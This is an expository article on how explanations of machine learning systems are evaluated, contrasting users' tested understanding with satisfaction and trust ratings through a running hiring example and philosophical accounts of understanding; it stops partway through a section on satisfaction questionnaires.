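# Judging explanations of machine learning systems by users' understanding or by their satisfaction and trust

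## What explanations of machine learning systems are for, and how they can be judged

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the outputs or workings of AI systems understandable to people. Most of it deals with machine learning, in which a computer fits a model to past examples instead of following rules written by people. XAI researchers have produced many methods for explaining such models, but they have been slower to settle how to judge the explanations. One way is to test what people can do after seeing an explanation, such as predict the system's output on a new case or spot its errors. Another is to ask people how satisfied they are with the explanation and how much they trust the system. The choice matters because how well people think they understand a model often differs from how well they actually do, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues noted in *Towards Human-centered Explainable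 AI* (2022).

### Why a trained model can be opaque

Suppose a company receives 200 applications for a job. A machine learning system scores each application from 0 to 100 using the applicant's work history and test results, and a hiring manager interviews the 20 applicants with the highest scores. If the system is a linear model, it multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so anyone who has the weights can calculate a score by hand. A small decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, is just as easy to follow. Rong and colleagues call these white-box models. A black-box model is one whose inner settings people can't access, perhaps because a vendor keeps them secret, or one that is too complex for a person to follow. A random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds. A neural network passes the application through layers of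 arithmetic that use thousands or even billions of numbers set by an automatic training process. A developer can print all these numbers and still not know why one applicant ranked 119th and another 120th.

Not every opaque system needs to be explained. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, gave postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples of systems that work without explaining themselves. They argued that explanation is unnecessary when bad results have no serious consequences, or when long study and real use have given people enough reason to trust the system. In their view, the need for explanation arises when the formal statement of the problem leaves out something people want from the system, which they called incompleteness. In the hiring case, a developer can measure how often the ranking agrees with past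 hiring decisions. Fairness is harder to measure because nobody can list in advance every form discrimination might take.

That gap affects three people differently. An applicant who came 120th wants to know why, and what she could change before she applies again. The hiring manager is responsible for the interview list and needs to know when to overrule the ranking. The developer wants to find out whether the system marks down women or older people across all applications and, if it does, to fix it.

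### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose that the applicant in 120th place has three years' experience and an eight-month gap in employment, and that the system gave her 54 points against an average of 60. Four common kinds of explanation might look like this for her score:

| Kind of explanation | What the applicant might read |
| --- | --- |
| Feature attribution | Average score: 60. Employment gap: −11. Test results: +8. Years of experience: −3. Your score: 54. |
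| Counterfactual | With no employment gap and five years' experience, you would have scored 76, enough for an interview. |
| Example-based | These three past applicants had the records most like yours. The system scored them 51, 55 and 56. |
| Rule-based | If an application shows an employment gap of over six months and less than five years' experience, the system scores it below 60. |

A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For an image, the scores usually appear as a heatmap laid over the picture. LIME and SHAP are two well-known attribution methods. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, fits a simple linear model to the results, and uses that model's weights as the scores. SHAP divides the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output among the parts of the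 input, as in the table. A counterfactual explanation suits someone who wants to know how to get a different result, such as a person whose loan application failed (Ma, 2024, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). An example-based method searches the training data for the cases most similar to the input. Rules can be read directly from a simple model, such as a decision tree, or produced by a separate method that approximates a complex model.

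All the explanations in the table are local, meaning they concern a single output. A global explanation describes the whole model, for instance by listing which inputs weigh most across all 200 applications. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected local explanations to suit people who need one decision justified, like the applicant, and global explanations to suit people searching for bias, like the developer.

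User studies have concentrated on a small part of this range. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 82 studies and found feature attributions in 58, examples in 14, rules in 10 and counterfactuals in 8. Sixty-nine used only local explanations. Feature attributions were also the most frequent kind in the broader review by Rong and colleagues. Much of what researchers know about users of XAI therefore concerns people looking at importance scores for single cases.

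### From an explanation to the goal it serves

The applicant, the manager and the developer each want something beyond the explanation itself. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) use the term "desiderata" for the goals an explanation should serve, such as fairness, accountability or human oversight. They sort the people who hold these goals into five classes, which *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) lists as users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. The hiring manager is a user, the applicant an affected party and the company a deployer.

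In Langer and colleagues' model, an explanation gives a person information, which improves the person's understanding of the system, and that understanding helps to satisfy the desideratum. If the desideratum remains unmet, someone has to change the explanation or try another kind. They also distinguish between a system being fair and people knowing whether it is fair, and understanding mainly provides the knowledge. A developer who discovers that the system marks down women knows that its ranking is unfair, but she still has to fix it.

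Hoffman and colleagues had drawn a similar chain in 2018. In the version in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), the user first receives some instruction and forms a mental model of how the system works. Experience with the system and its explanations refines that mental model. A better mental model should improve performance and lead to appropriate reliance, which means following the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Hoffman and colleagues call the diagram deficient as a psychological model, but they meant it to show the points at which an evaluator has to measure something.

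A study can measure four things: the correctness of the explanation, users' ratings, users' tested abilities, and the quality of people's decisions with the system. Correctness, also called faithfulness, is how accurately the explanation reflects what drove the system's output. Researchers can estimate it without users, and *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of methods for doing so. In one, researchers remove or alter inputs in order of their importance scores and check whether the model's predictions get worse, as they should if the scores are right. In the other, they build artificial data in which they know what part of the input matters, then measure how much the explanation overlaps with that part. The two families can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

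People may understand an explanation without understanding the model it describes. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues cite a study in which most of the medical experts found the charts easy to interpret and could identify the major and minor factors, but did not come to understand how the model behaved. Researchers therefore have to decide which kind of understanding they want to study.

Researchers assess understanding, the middle of the chain, by collecting ratings or by scoring people on tasks. Ratings can measure felt understanding (how well a person believes they understand), trust, or explanation satisfaction. *Measures for explainable AI* defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they sufficiently understand the system being explained, and provides a short questionnaire for it, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Tasks measure tested understanding, which is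 what a person shows they can do. In forward simulation, the person predicts the system's output for a given input, and in counterfactual simulation, they predict how the output would change if the input changed. Prediction is only one of several abilities, which the abilities-based account of understanding sorts into six clusters, from recognizing what an output means to designing a system.

A satisfaction rating has no obvious place on the chain. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) separates measures of the explanation from measures of its effects, and describes one framework that counts satisfaction with the explanation and mental models among the effects. But a user who ticks "I agree strongly" could be judging the explanation or describing her own state of mind, and her rating would be the same in both cases.

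Finally, an explanation can be judged by the quality of the decisions that people make with the system. The test is whether the manager chooses better candidates with the ranking and its explanations than she would alone, or than the system would alone. This measure comes closest to what the company cares about, but its results are hard to diagnose. A poor interview list could come from an incorrect explanation, a correct one that the manager misread, or a manager who was in a hurry and read nothing. Even a good list could come from a manager who understood nothing and followed an accurate ranking.

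### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no users at all

Researchers also choose how closely a study should resemble real use, and they still rely on three levels from Doshi-Velez and Kim. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real job. For example, hiring managers draw up interview lists from real applications. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task that stands in for real use, called a proxy task. For example, volunteers from the internet might predict how the system would rank invented applicants. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formula and involves no people. The formula might count the conditions in a rule or compute one of the correctness scores above. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought formulas were most appropriate for kinds of model that experiments with people had already validated. They also wanted each level to inform the others, so that a good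 score on a formula would reflect good performance in practice.

The same level can include both ratings and tests. Among the human-grounded experiments that Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest, one measures preference by showing people pairs of explanations and asking which is better. Another is forward simulation. A third is a backward version of counterfactual simulation, in which people see an output and say what would have to change in the input to produce a different one. For application-grounded studies, they recommend an unusually demanding comparison with how much explanations written by humans help other people do the same task.

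Two terms from psychology describe the quality of any such measure. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error. If a manager's trust score varies from day to day while nothing else changes, its reliability is low. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is meant to measure. A "trust" questionnaire that mostly measures whether people like the screen design has poor construct validity, even if its scores are steady.

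Studies also differ in how many versions of an explanation each person sees. In a between-participants design, each person sees one version and the researchers compare groups. Baer and colleagues, for instance, randomly assigned 200 people to four levels of correctness. In a within-participants design, everyone sees every version. This requires fewer people, but seeing one version can affect how a person responds to the next. Rong and colleagues found that slightly more than 55% of the studies they reviewed used a between-participants design, about 30% used a within-participants design, and the rest combined the two. Researchers who need specialists tend to choose the within-participants design. One medical study in the review had only 14 clinicians, and another had only 5 radiologists.

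### How often studies use ratings and tests

Most XAI papers involve no users. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 XAI papers in a large database and could confirm an evaluation with people in 128 of them, or 0.7%. That is probably an undercount, because their search found user studies only if the title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user experiment" or "human evaluation". An earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, put the share at one in five. Many of the 128 evaluations asked participants little more than whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no, and 13 of the papers did not report how many people took part.

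Rong and colleagues sampled 97 papers with user studies from leading conferences. Of these, 22 asked users to rate their own understanding and 25 tested it. Only 9 did both, and well over half did neither. Trust was measured in 31 papers, satisfaction in 10, and the performance of people working with an AI system in 20. The 9 papers that both rated and tested understanding are especially useful, because only a study with both measures can show whether they agree.

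The pattern is different in healthcare, where Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that 33 of 82 studies assessed understanding, 17 of them only through users' own reports. Two used questionnaires to test what users had understood. Thirty-one studies assessed trust and 11 assessed satisfaction. Clinicians' limited time may partly explain the difference, since the studies had 34.5 participants on average and about half of the purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer.

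Other reviews suggest more strongly that ratings dominate. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites two of them, one of which found that many studies relied heavily on ratings of satisfaction, trust and confidence. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports that satisfaction and the joint performance of people and AI are the most common measures in the field, which is hard to reconcile with 10 papers on satisfaction out of 97. The reviews must disagree partly because they drew on different research communities. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, observed that machine learning researchers prefer numerical measures, while specialists in human-computer interaction prefer studies with people. Labelling also contributes to the disagreement, since one review can count "I understand how the system works"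 as satisfaction and another can count it as felt understanding.

User studies of explainable AI often give inconsistent results on trust, usability, understanding and task performance. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites Rong and colleagues, who attribute this mainly to differences in evaluation method. For example, two teams can study the same kind of explanation and reach opposite conclusions because one used a questionnaire and the other used a test.

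## Understanding defined by what a person can do

Two teams that reach opposite conclusions about the same explanation may mean different things by "understanding". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on the field's open problems, lists the lack of a clear account of understanding as one of them. People may use different mental abilities to learn why a system produced a single output and to study a simple model that imitates the whole system, so one notion of understanding may not cover both.

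In 2024, Speith, Crook and colleagues proposed an account of understanding for XAI based on what people can do. They suggested that someone who understands some aspect of an AI system typically has one or more abilities related to it, such as predicting the system's outputs or changing them. On their account, a person with a greater ability of this kind also understands that aspect better, other things being equal.

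### Four requirements for a useful concept

Speith and colleagues first set out what would make a concept of understanding useful in XAI. It has to make sense across disciplines, because a lawyer may demand that people understand a hiring system while a programmer builds a tool for understanding it, and both need to mean the same thing by "understanding". It also has to be versatile. The proposal for a European AI Act referred to sufficient understanding of AI systems, but what is sufficient differs for the applicant, the manager and the developer.

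Third, researchers must be able to measure understanding in a study, so they need to tie it to behavior they can observe. Finally, the concept should make clear how understanding contributes to goals such as fairness.

To show that abilities meet the first requirement, Speith and colleagues pointed to several fields that already use them. In education, the revised version of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals, runs from remembering to creating. In research on AI and causation, Pearl and Mackenzie's "ladder" has levels for noticing associations, intervening, and reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. Researchers who study human operators use the concept of situation awareness, which ranges from perceiving what is happening to projecting what will happen next. These lists overlap considerably, and many run from easier to harder abilities, but they differ in the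 details, so Speith and colleagues drew up a new list for XAI.

This agreement between fields shows that abilities are practical to measure, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that understanding consists of abilities. A school examiner can use pupils' abilities to find out whether they understand, even if understanding only produces those abilities.

### Six clusters of abilities

The new list has six clusters: recognizing, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. Speith and colleagues illustrate them with a hiring system very similar to the one that ranked the applicant with the employment gap 120th.

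Recognizing means grasping what a piece of information stands for. The manager recognizes the system's output if she knows that 120 is a rank and that low ranks are good. She can then follow the ranking even if she knows nothing else about the system. Recognizing can be hard for laypeople, because many formats XAI researchers use, such as heatmaps and correlation matrices, mean little to them without good labels. An applicant who reads "Employment gap: −11" might reasonably think the number refers to months instead of points.

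Assessing means judging accurately when an output, or some other aspect of the system, is inadequate or unreasonable, or is too likely to be. The manager may read the rank correctly and still not know whether 120th is a sensible place for this applicant. Sometimes ordinary background knowledge is enough, as when an image classifier labels a person as a gorilla. Judging fairness is harder and may require information about how the system arrived at its output. People need to assess a system before they can respond sensibly, whether by asking for more explanation, abandoning the system or taking its operator to court.

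Predicting means anticipating, at least roughly, what the system will do with a given input. An applicant who knows the rule in the earlier example can predict that a friend with a nine-month gap and two years' experience will score below 60, whether or not she thinks the friend deserves it. The manager, by contrast, may recognize an absurd ranking when she sees one but be unable to predict it. Predicting depends more on experience with the particular system than assessing does. People can learn to predict by watching inputs and outputs, without knowing how the system works, although some insight into its workings often helps.

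Intervening means acting on a system to achieve a goal. An applicant intervenes when she changes her input, for instance by mentioning a qualification she knows the system rewards. A developer can also change how the system processes its inputs. Unlike prediction, which goes from conditions to their likely result, intervening requires a person to reason backward from the result she wants to the changes that would produce it.

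In the earlier example, the feature attribution subtracted 11 points for the applicant's employment gap and 3 for her experience. If she assumed that having no gap and five years' experience would restore those points, she would expect a score of 54 + 11 + 3 = 68. According to the counterfactual explanation, she would have scored 76 with those changes. The two explanations can both be correct, because the attribution compares her score with the average and doesn't measure the effect of a particular change. The attribution may therefore help her see what counted against her but mislead her about what to do next.

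Explaining can mean giving causal information about an event or describing how something works in terms of its parts. An explanation can be more or less complete. If the hiring system is a decision tree, the manager partly explains a score by pointing to the employment gap, but a complete explanation would describe every branching point, how the points are arranged, and how they combine to produce the score. Speith and colleagues put explaining on the same level as intervening because both require some knowledge of the system's inputs or processes. Only explaining requires a person to put that knowledge into words, so an applicant could work out by trial and error which phrases raise her score without being able to say why they do. A lawyer could learn to explain the system well but be unable to alter it, because intervening may require technical skill that explaining does not.

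Designing, the most demanding cluster, means specifying which components a system needs, how to organize them, and how they work together to meet its requirements, whereas intervening may only involve adjusting a value. A complete explanation of all the components and their interactions is in effect a design, but a partial explanation is often good enough for its purpose, while half a design is of limited use. Speith and colleagues don't count training a neural network as designing it, because the people who train it don't specify how it works. By that strict standard, developers can build a working neural network without understanding it in the highest sense.

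In user studies, researchers have used tasks from the assessing, predicting, intervening and explaining clusters. They mostly take recognizing for granted, and Speith and colleagues knew of no study that had tested designing.

### Why the pyramid is not a ladder

Speith and colleagues draw the clusters as a pyramid, with recognizing at the bottom and designing at the top, to indicate that the higher abilities tend to be more demanding. They don't claim that everyone acquires the abilities in that order. A data scientist who knows nothing about the job may be able to explain every step that led to the applicant's score but unable to assess whether the score was appropriate.

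Difficulty also depends on what a person is trying to understand. It may be fairly easy to assess whether one score relied on a protected attribute, such as sex, and much harder to assess whether the whole system is fair. A task that requires a "high" ability can therefore be easier than one that requires a "low" ability.

Not every explanation should be designed to teach the skills at the top of the pyramid. A manager who only needs to notice bad rankings gains little from learning to design a ranking system, and a long technical explanation may take time she needs for reading applications. Researchers therefore cannot treat success on one kind of task as a substitute for testing another, even one lower on the pyramid.

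### Which abilities fairness requires

Defining understanding by what a person can do is most useful for connecting understanding to what people want from it. For example, people may want a system to be fair. Langer and colleagues call this desire "substantially" satisfied when the system is fair, and "epistemically" satisfied when people know whether it is fair. Speith and colleagues add the abilities that each kind of satisfaction requires, which depend on the person.

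An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to assess the output in her own case, particularly whether a protected attribute influenced it. A feature attribution could help, but the applicant in the example would also have to draw an inference from it. Although her explanation doesn't mention sex, if her eight-month gap was maternity leave, she needs to be able to recognize that a penalty for gaps may still disadvantage women.

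An outside auditor has to judge whether the system as a whole meets a chosen definition of fairness, for example when half of the 200 applicants are women but only four women reach the top 20. The auditor also has to predict reliably whether the system's outputs will continue to meet that definition, since a system that met it for last year's applicants may not meet it for next year's.

None of these abilities involves changing the system. To make it fair, a developer must be able to intervene on its internal processing. Speith and colleagues also discuss Rudin, a computer scientist who rejects black-box models for high-stakes decisions because it is hard to tell whether their decisions are fair. If fairness required a model that people can follow from start to finish, someone would need to be able to design one.

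Some goals, such as human oversight, include understanding, since nobody can oversee a system properly without understanding it to some extent. Another is what the philosopher Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which includes being able to find one's way through a system of rules and hold decision-makers to account. Speith and colleagues apply this to a job applicant, who needs to predict whether she will get an interview and, if the company turns her down, to intervene by improving her next application. To hold the company to account, she must be able to assess whether the rejection was appropriate. She may also need the hiring manager to be able to explain why the system's criteria are good ones.

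This gives researchers a practical way to choose a test. If a company provides explanations so that applicants can contest decisions, a study in which volunteers predict the system's scores measures the wrong ability. But Speith and colleagues support these links with worked examples, and call for further research on how particular abilities relate to particular desiderata. Even having the right ability would not guarantee the desired result, because a developer who knows how to repair an unfair system still needs her employer to let her do it.

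### From a house fire to "what if" questions

The philosophical argument for defining understanding by abilities starts with people who know the right explanation but still don't seem to understand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes understanding why something is so from understanding a whole subject. The applicant mostly wants to understand why, while the auditor mostly wants to understand the whole subject. Much of the debate about abilities concerns understanding why.

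Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* adapts an example from Pritchard in which a family comes home to find that its house has burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and the chief tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. The boy now knows that the house burned down because of faulty wiring, since he heard it from a reliable source. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard concludes that he doesn't understand why the house burned down.

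Hills makes a similar point with a moral example. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer on modern farms, and that someone learns this from an authority she rightly trusts. If she can't answer when a friend asks about fish, or about animals raised in better conditions, she doesn't understand why eating meat is wrong. According to Hills, she would have to be able to follow someone else's explanation, give one in her own words, and reason from the explanation to the conclusion and from the conclusion back to the explanation. She would also have to be able to reason in both directions in a similar but not identical case.

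Grimm credits the boy with more understanding. For Grimm, understanding why something happened means grasping how a change in the cause would have changed the effect, and a person who grasps this can answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. If the boy sees that the house would probably still be standing had the wiring been sound, he understands a little. The fire chief, who can answer many more such questions, understands more. Grimm compares the boy to a cook who knows that onions are making his eyes water but doesn't know which compounds are responsible. It would be odd to say that the cook has no understanding of his tears.

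Counterfactual simulation in XAI studies is close to Grimm's test. His view also explains why scores on such a test should come in degrees.

*A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (Stuart, 2025) summarizes De Regt's view that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is internally consistent. A theory is intelligible to particular scientists if its qualities make it easy for them to use, for example to build models. One sign of this is that they can see the theory's characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. A hiring manager would show something similar if she could tell, without running the system, that a longer employment gap would lower a score.

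Delarivière and Van Kerkhove tie understanding to abilities most closely in *The mark of understanding* (2021). They hold that to say a person understands something is to say that she has enough of the abilities appropriate to it in the context, whereas Hills leaves open whether abilities make up understanding or merely result from it. They mean a range of abilities, over a range of circumstances. A student who has memorized the answer to one question has a limited ability, but she will fail if the examiner rephrases the question or asks her to apply the answer. Which abilities matter, and how many are enough, differs between mathematics, physics and everyday life. Speith and colleagues' list can be read as an attempt to specify this for AI systems.

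### The case for mental representations

Not all philosophers treat abilities as the basis of understanding. In *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013), Wilkenfeld argued that to understand something is to have a mental representation of it that one could manipulate in useful ways. On this view, a developer understands the hiring system because of the model of it in her head, and her ability to predict or repair the system shows that the model is good.

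Delarivière and Van Kerkhove have two replies. The first is that nobody can look into another person's mind. If Euclid's understanding of geometry consisted of what went on in his head, only he could have known whether he had any, and even he might have been mistaken, because people are often wrong about how their own minds work. The second is that Wilkenfeld relies on abilities to say which representations count. A representation has to be useful, and people find out whether it is by seeing what its owner can do with it. If a highly competent person turned out to have an unexpected representation, Delarivière and Van Kerkhove would widen the list of good representations rather than deny that she understood.

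These replies are strong for XAI, since a user study can only record what participants do, including what they write and say. They are less convincing as an argument about what understanding is, because detecting something by its effects doesn't show that it consists of those effects. A doctor can diagnose an infection from a fever, for example, though the fever is only a symptom.

Representations also matter in practice. Suppose a manager believes that the system marks down applicants for living far from the office, when it marks them down for employment gaps, and the two happen to go together among this year's applicants. She will predict the scores well until the pattern changes. To catch her mistake, a tester has to include applicants who live far away and have no gap. Wilkenfeld (2017), in *Muddy understanding*, later argued that the accuracy of a representation and the abilities it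 brings are separate standards for judging someone's understanding.

Philosophers also have a narrower disagreement about what kind of ability understanding involves. Many infer that understanding is a form of know-how, like knowing how to swim. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, argues instead that the abilities that make up understanding are the cognitive ones found in ordinary knowledge of facts. The abilities on Hills's list fit that description well, but intervening and designing fit it less well because they can require practical technique. If Sullivan is right, a developer's skill at altering code may not be part of her understanding of the system.

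### Objections and how well the replies work

The philosopher Krishnan, who is skeptical of the whole vocabulary of explainability, objected in 2020 that abilities look more like a consequence of interpretability than interpretability itself. The same objection applies to understanding, because a manager who speaks the company's language poorly may understand exactly why the system ranked the applicant 120th and still fail a test that asks her to explain it.

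Speith and colleagues accept that abilities may not completely capture the concept of understanding, but reply that in many situations people need the ability itself. If the company owes the applicant an explanation, a manager who understands the ranking but can't explain it is no help to the applicant. This reply works well when the question is whether the company has met its obligation, but less well in a study that compares explanations, because the manager's poor score would count against the explanation even though the problem was her vocabulary. The best remedy is to test her in more than one way. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove's version of the account supports this, because it gives a person who can't articulate what she understands a lower degree of understanding but still credits her other abilities.

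The reverse worry is that someone may appear to have the ability without understanding anything, by repeating an explanation word for word or guessing the right output. Speith and colleagues answer that neither counts as really explaining or predicting, so a test that someone can pass this way is careless. A researcher can instead ask participants to put the explanation in their own words or to predict the output for a range of altered cases.

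This reply succeeds against the objection about luck. Suppose the system outputs only whether an applicant gets an interview. If 20 of 200 applicants get one, a participant who always answers "no interview" will be right in 90% of cases. If the researcher instead picks ten cases, five with each outcome, the same participant gets only five right, and someone who tosses a coin for each answer has about one chance in a thousand of getting all ten right.

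A prediction test is less successful at detecting a lack of understanding in people who follow a procedure. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that a person can observe a transparent process and replicate it without understanding the underlying phenomenon. It compares this to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone answers questions in Chinese by following written rules without knowing the language. Similarly, a participant with a printout of a small decision tree can trace each application to the right score, and she will get the altered cases right too. Yet she may have no idea why the tree uses employment gaps or whether it should, and only a test of a different ability, such as assessing or explaining, would reveal this lack of understanding.

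Krishnan's most radical suggestion is to stop trying to define vague terms like "understanding" and work directly on the desiderata. If the company wants a fair ranking, it should measure whether the ranking is fair. Speith and colleagues give two reasons to keep studying understanding. The same gaps in people's understanding often hinder different desiderata, and a common list of abilities helps researchers recognize those gaps. People may also need an explanation even when a system already has every property they want, because they still have to find out that it does.

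Krishnan is partly right. A developer who wants the system to select men and women at similar rates can count the people it selects, adjust the system and count again, and she may never need an explanation. The applicant can't do this because she has only her own rejection and no access to the other 199 applications. She wants to know whether the company treated her fairly. Understanding is part of the goal for her and for anyone responsible for overseeing the system, so aiming directly at the goal still requires understanding.

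These replies don't show that understanding is just a set of abilities, and Speith and colleagues don't claim that it is. They set out to provide a useful concept for XAI and left the metaphysical definition to others. Someone with a more demanding philosophical view of understanding can still treat their tests as fallible signs of it.

### Comprehension, enabledness and skill

Two other accounts classify understanding differently, and each shows something that a list of abilities can miss. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) divides understanding into comprehension, which is knowing that something is the case, and "enabledness", which is knowing how to do something. Each can range from shallow to deep.

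The main example is a short computer program that prints a song about 99 bottles, with one bottle fewer in each verse until none are left. A person with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song and that the lines repeat as long as the counter is above zero. Someone with deep comprehension understands how lowering the counter eventually stops the program, and may notice that it will print "1 bottles" near the end. A person with shallow enabledness can make the song start at 77, while someone with deep enabledness can rewrite the program so that it no longer prints "1 bottles".

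Speith and colleagues would describe much of this as abilities. Noticing the faulty line is assessing, and changing the starting number is intervening. Buschmeier and colleagues concede that comprehension becomes observable only through what people can do. Separating comprehension from ability is still useful because they can develop at different speeds. Native English speakers use "I am reading" and "I read" correctly without being able to explain the difference. With practice, a skill can become so automatic that people are no longer aware of the reasons behind it. Conversely, someone may know a great deal about spinning wheels and fibers but be unable to spin a usable thread.

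Buschmeier and colleagues think extreme mismatches are rare, since deep enabledness usually needs some comprehension. Where a mismatch is possible, they suggest combining a task with questions about how and why the person did it. For example, if the participant who traces the decision tree with her finger gets every score right but can't say why the tree produces them, her comprehension is probably shallow. They caution, though, that someone whose conceptual knowledge is still developing can produce the same result.

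Stuart objects that "ability" covers too much. People with excellent eyesight can see more than people with slightly worse eyesight, but they don't understand more. A doctor who can spot a tumor in an X-ray does have some understanding, and Stuart thinks this is because she has a skill. Skills are specific to a task, and people acquire them through deliberate practice and have some control over when to use them. On his account, a person has pragmatic understanding of a system if she has the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully to achieve her goals, and deserves credit for having gained those skills.

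Stuart also rejects Bengson's view that this kind of understanding is an intellectual grasp of a method. He cites Poliseli's four-year study of ecologists, which found that they often developed their skills before anyone had made the corresponding methods explicit. It would be strange to say that they understood nothing until someone wrote the method down.

The requirement that skills be robust is useful for XAI. A manager who can predict scores only while an explanation is on her screen may be relying on the explanation rather than her own skill, and a researcher could check by removing it or changing the type of job. The requirement of credit fits XAI less well. Stuart links credit to effort, and he describes understanding that comes very easily, such as learning a new traffic sign, as a "deviant" kind that earns no praise. But people who design explanations are trying to save users effort.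 If one explanation lets the manager spot bad rankings after five minutes and another takes her a week of hard study, the first is better, even if she deserves less praise for learning from it.

### Why self-reports do not count

On the abilities-based account, a researcher has to make sure that participants reliably have the ability in question. Speith and colleagues conclude that this rules out subjective measures such as self-reports, because a rating can't distinguish a person who has the ability from one who only feels that she understands. They cite a 2002 study in which Rozenblit and Keil had people explain everyday objects with the help of diagrams and found that the participants had systematically overrated their understanding. Ordinary speech allows for the same mistake, as in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a student who thought she understood a subject until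 she saw her grade.

The problem is more serious when the people who give an explanation and the people who receive it have different interests. A company that wants to avoid complaints might prefer an explanation that makes rejected applicants feel well informed, whether or not they can assess the decision. The company could then score well on a questionnaire about how well applicants understood, even if it had misled them.

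This is a good reason not to use a rating as a measure of tested understanding. The rating still has some value, because felt understanding may affect whether an applicant appeals or a manager asks for help. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove are equally firm that a feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, but they allow that it might be indirect evidence of it in the right conditions. Stuart leaves more room for self-assessment. One version of his account requires a person to recognize correctly that she has the relevant skills, while another requires only that she have them. A manager who can reliably spot bad rankings but doubts her own judgment would understand the system only on the second version, and she might fail to overrule the ranking when she should.

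## Measuring satisfaction with questionnaires

XAI researchers usually use a short questionnaire to measure how well users feel they understand a system. The best known is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues published in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018).

### Goodness and satisfaction

Hoffman and colleagues distinguish the goodness of an explanation from users' satisfaction with it. Researchers judge goodness by reading the explanation and completing a yes-or-no checklist, with items such as whether it has enough detail and whether it lets users know how reliable the system is. These researchers shouldn't be the people who built the system, and they can judge goodness before anyone has used it. Users judge satisfaction after they have worked with the system and its explanations.

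The Goodness Checklist and the satisfaction scale contain almost the same statements, so the main difference is who answers and when. A researcher might tick "sufficiently detailed" for the feature attribution in the hiring example because it accounts for every point of the score. The applicant might disagree because it doesn't explain why a gap should lower the score by 11 points.

Dodge and Burnett (2020), in *Position*, argue that satisfaction ratings work for one or a few explanations but not for a method that produces thousands. Their example is a system that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime and explains each prediction by counting similar people in its training data. One explanation listed eight similar people, of whom only two had reoffended, yet the system predicted that this offender would reoffend. Explanations that undermine the prediction like this are rare,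 and participants in a study see only a few cases, so most would rate the method without seeing its worst failure. Dodge and Burnett found this failure by generating explanations for the whole test set and looking at their distribution.

Dodge and Burnett also describe a deliberately bad fix. If the data contain 80 similar people, 20 of whom reoffended, the altered explanation mentions only those 20. It never contradicts a prediction, but users don't learn about the other 60, and may well be more satisfied as a result. They expect most researchers to rate the new version lower on goodness, but admit that nobody has a way to calculate how much lower.

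### What users rate

The version of the scale in *Measures for explainable AI* has seven statements, each with five possible answers from "I agree strongly" to "I disagree strongly". The first statement is that the user knows from the explanation how the system works. The next three are that the explanation is satisfying, has enough detail and seems complete. The last three are that it tells the user how to use the system, helps with the user's goals and shows how accurate the system is. Researchers usually average the answers into one score.

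The 2018 and 2023 definitions of satisfaction both describe users' feeling that they understand the system, though the later one adds the word "sufficiently". *Measures for explainable AI* warns that people may say they are satisfied when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed, and it treats satisfaction as one of six things to measure, along with goodness, mental models, curiosity, trust, and the joint performance of the user and the AI. The 2018 paper explicitly presents it as a hypothesis that satisfying explanations lead to good mental models. A researcher who infers from the satisfaction scale alone that users understood the system is therefore assuming what Hoffman and colleagues wanted to test.

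### The case for asking users

The best argument for satisfaction ratings is that users know what they wanted to find out. Hoffman and colleagues hold that whether something counts as an explanation depends on what a person needs, already knows and is trying to do. In a prediction test, the researcher chooses the question. But an applicant may not care about predicting other people's scores, and she is the best judge of whether the explanation addressed her own question.

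Answers to a single question can also reveal a real gap in an explanation, which a designer could then address. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, participants saw a curve with a heatmap over the part that determined the AI's classification. Even when the heatmap was fully correct, fewer than 35% agreed that the explanation seemed complete. It was in fact incomplete, because the heatmap showed where to look but not which class a peak or a valley there led to.

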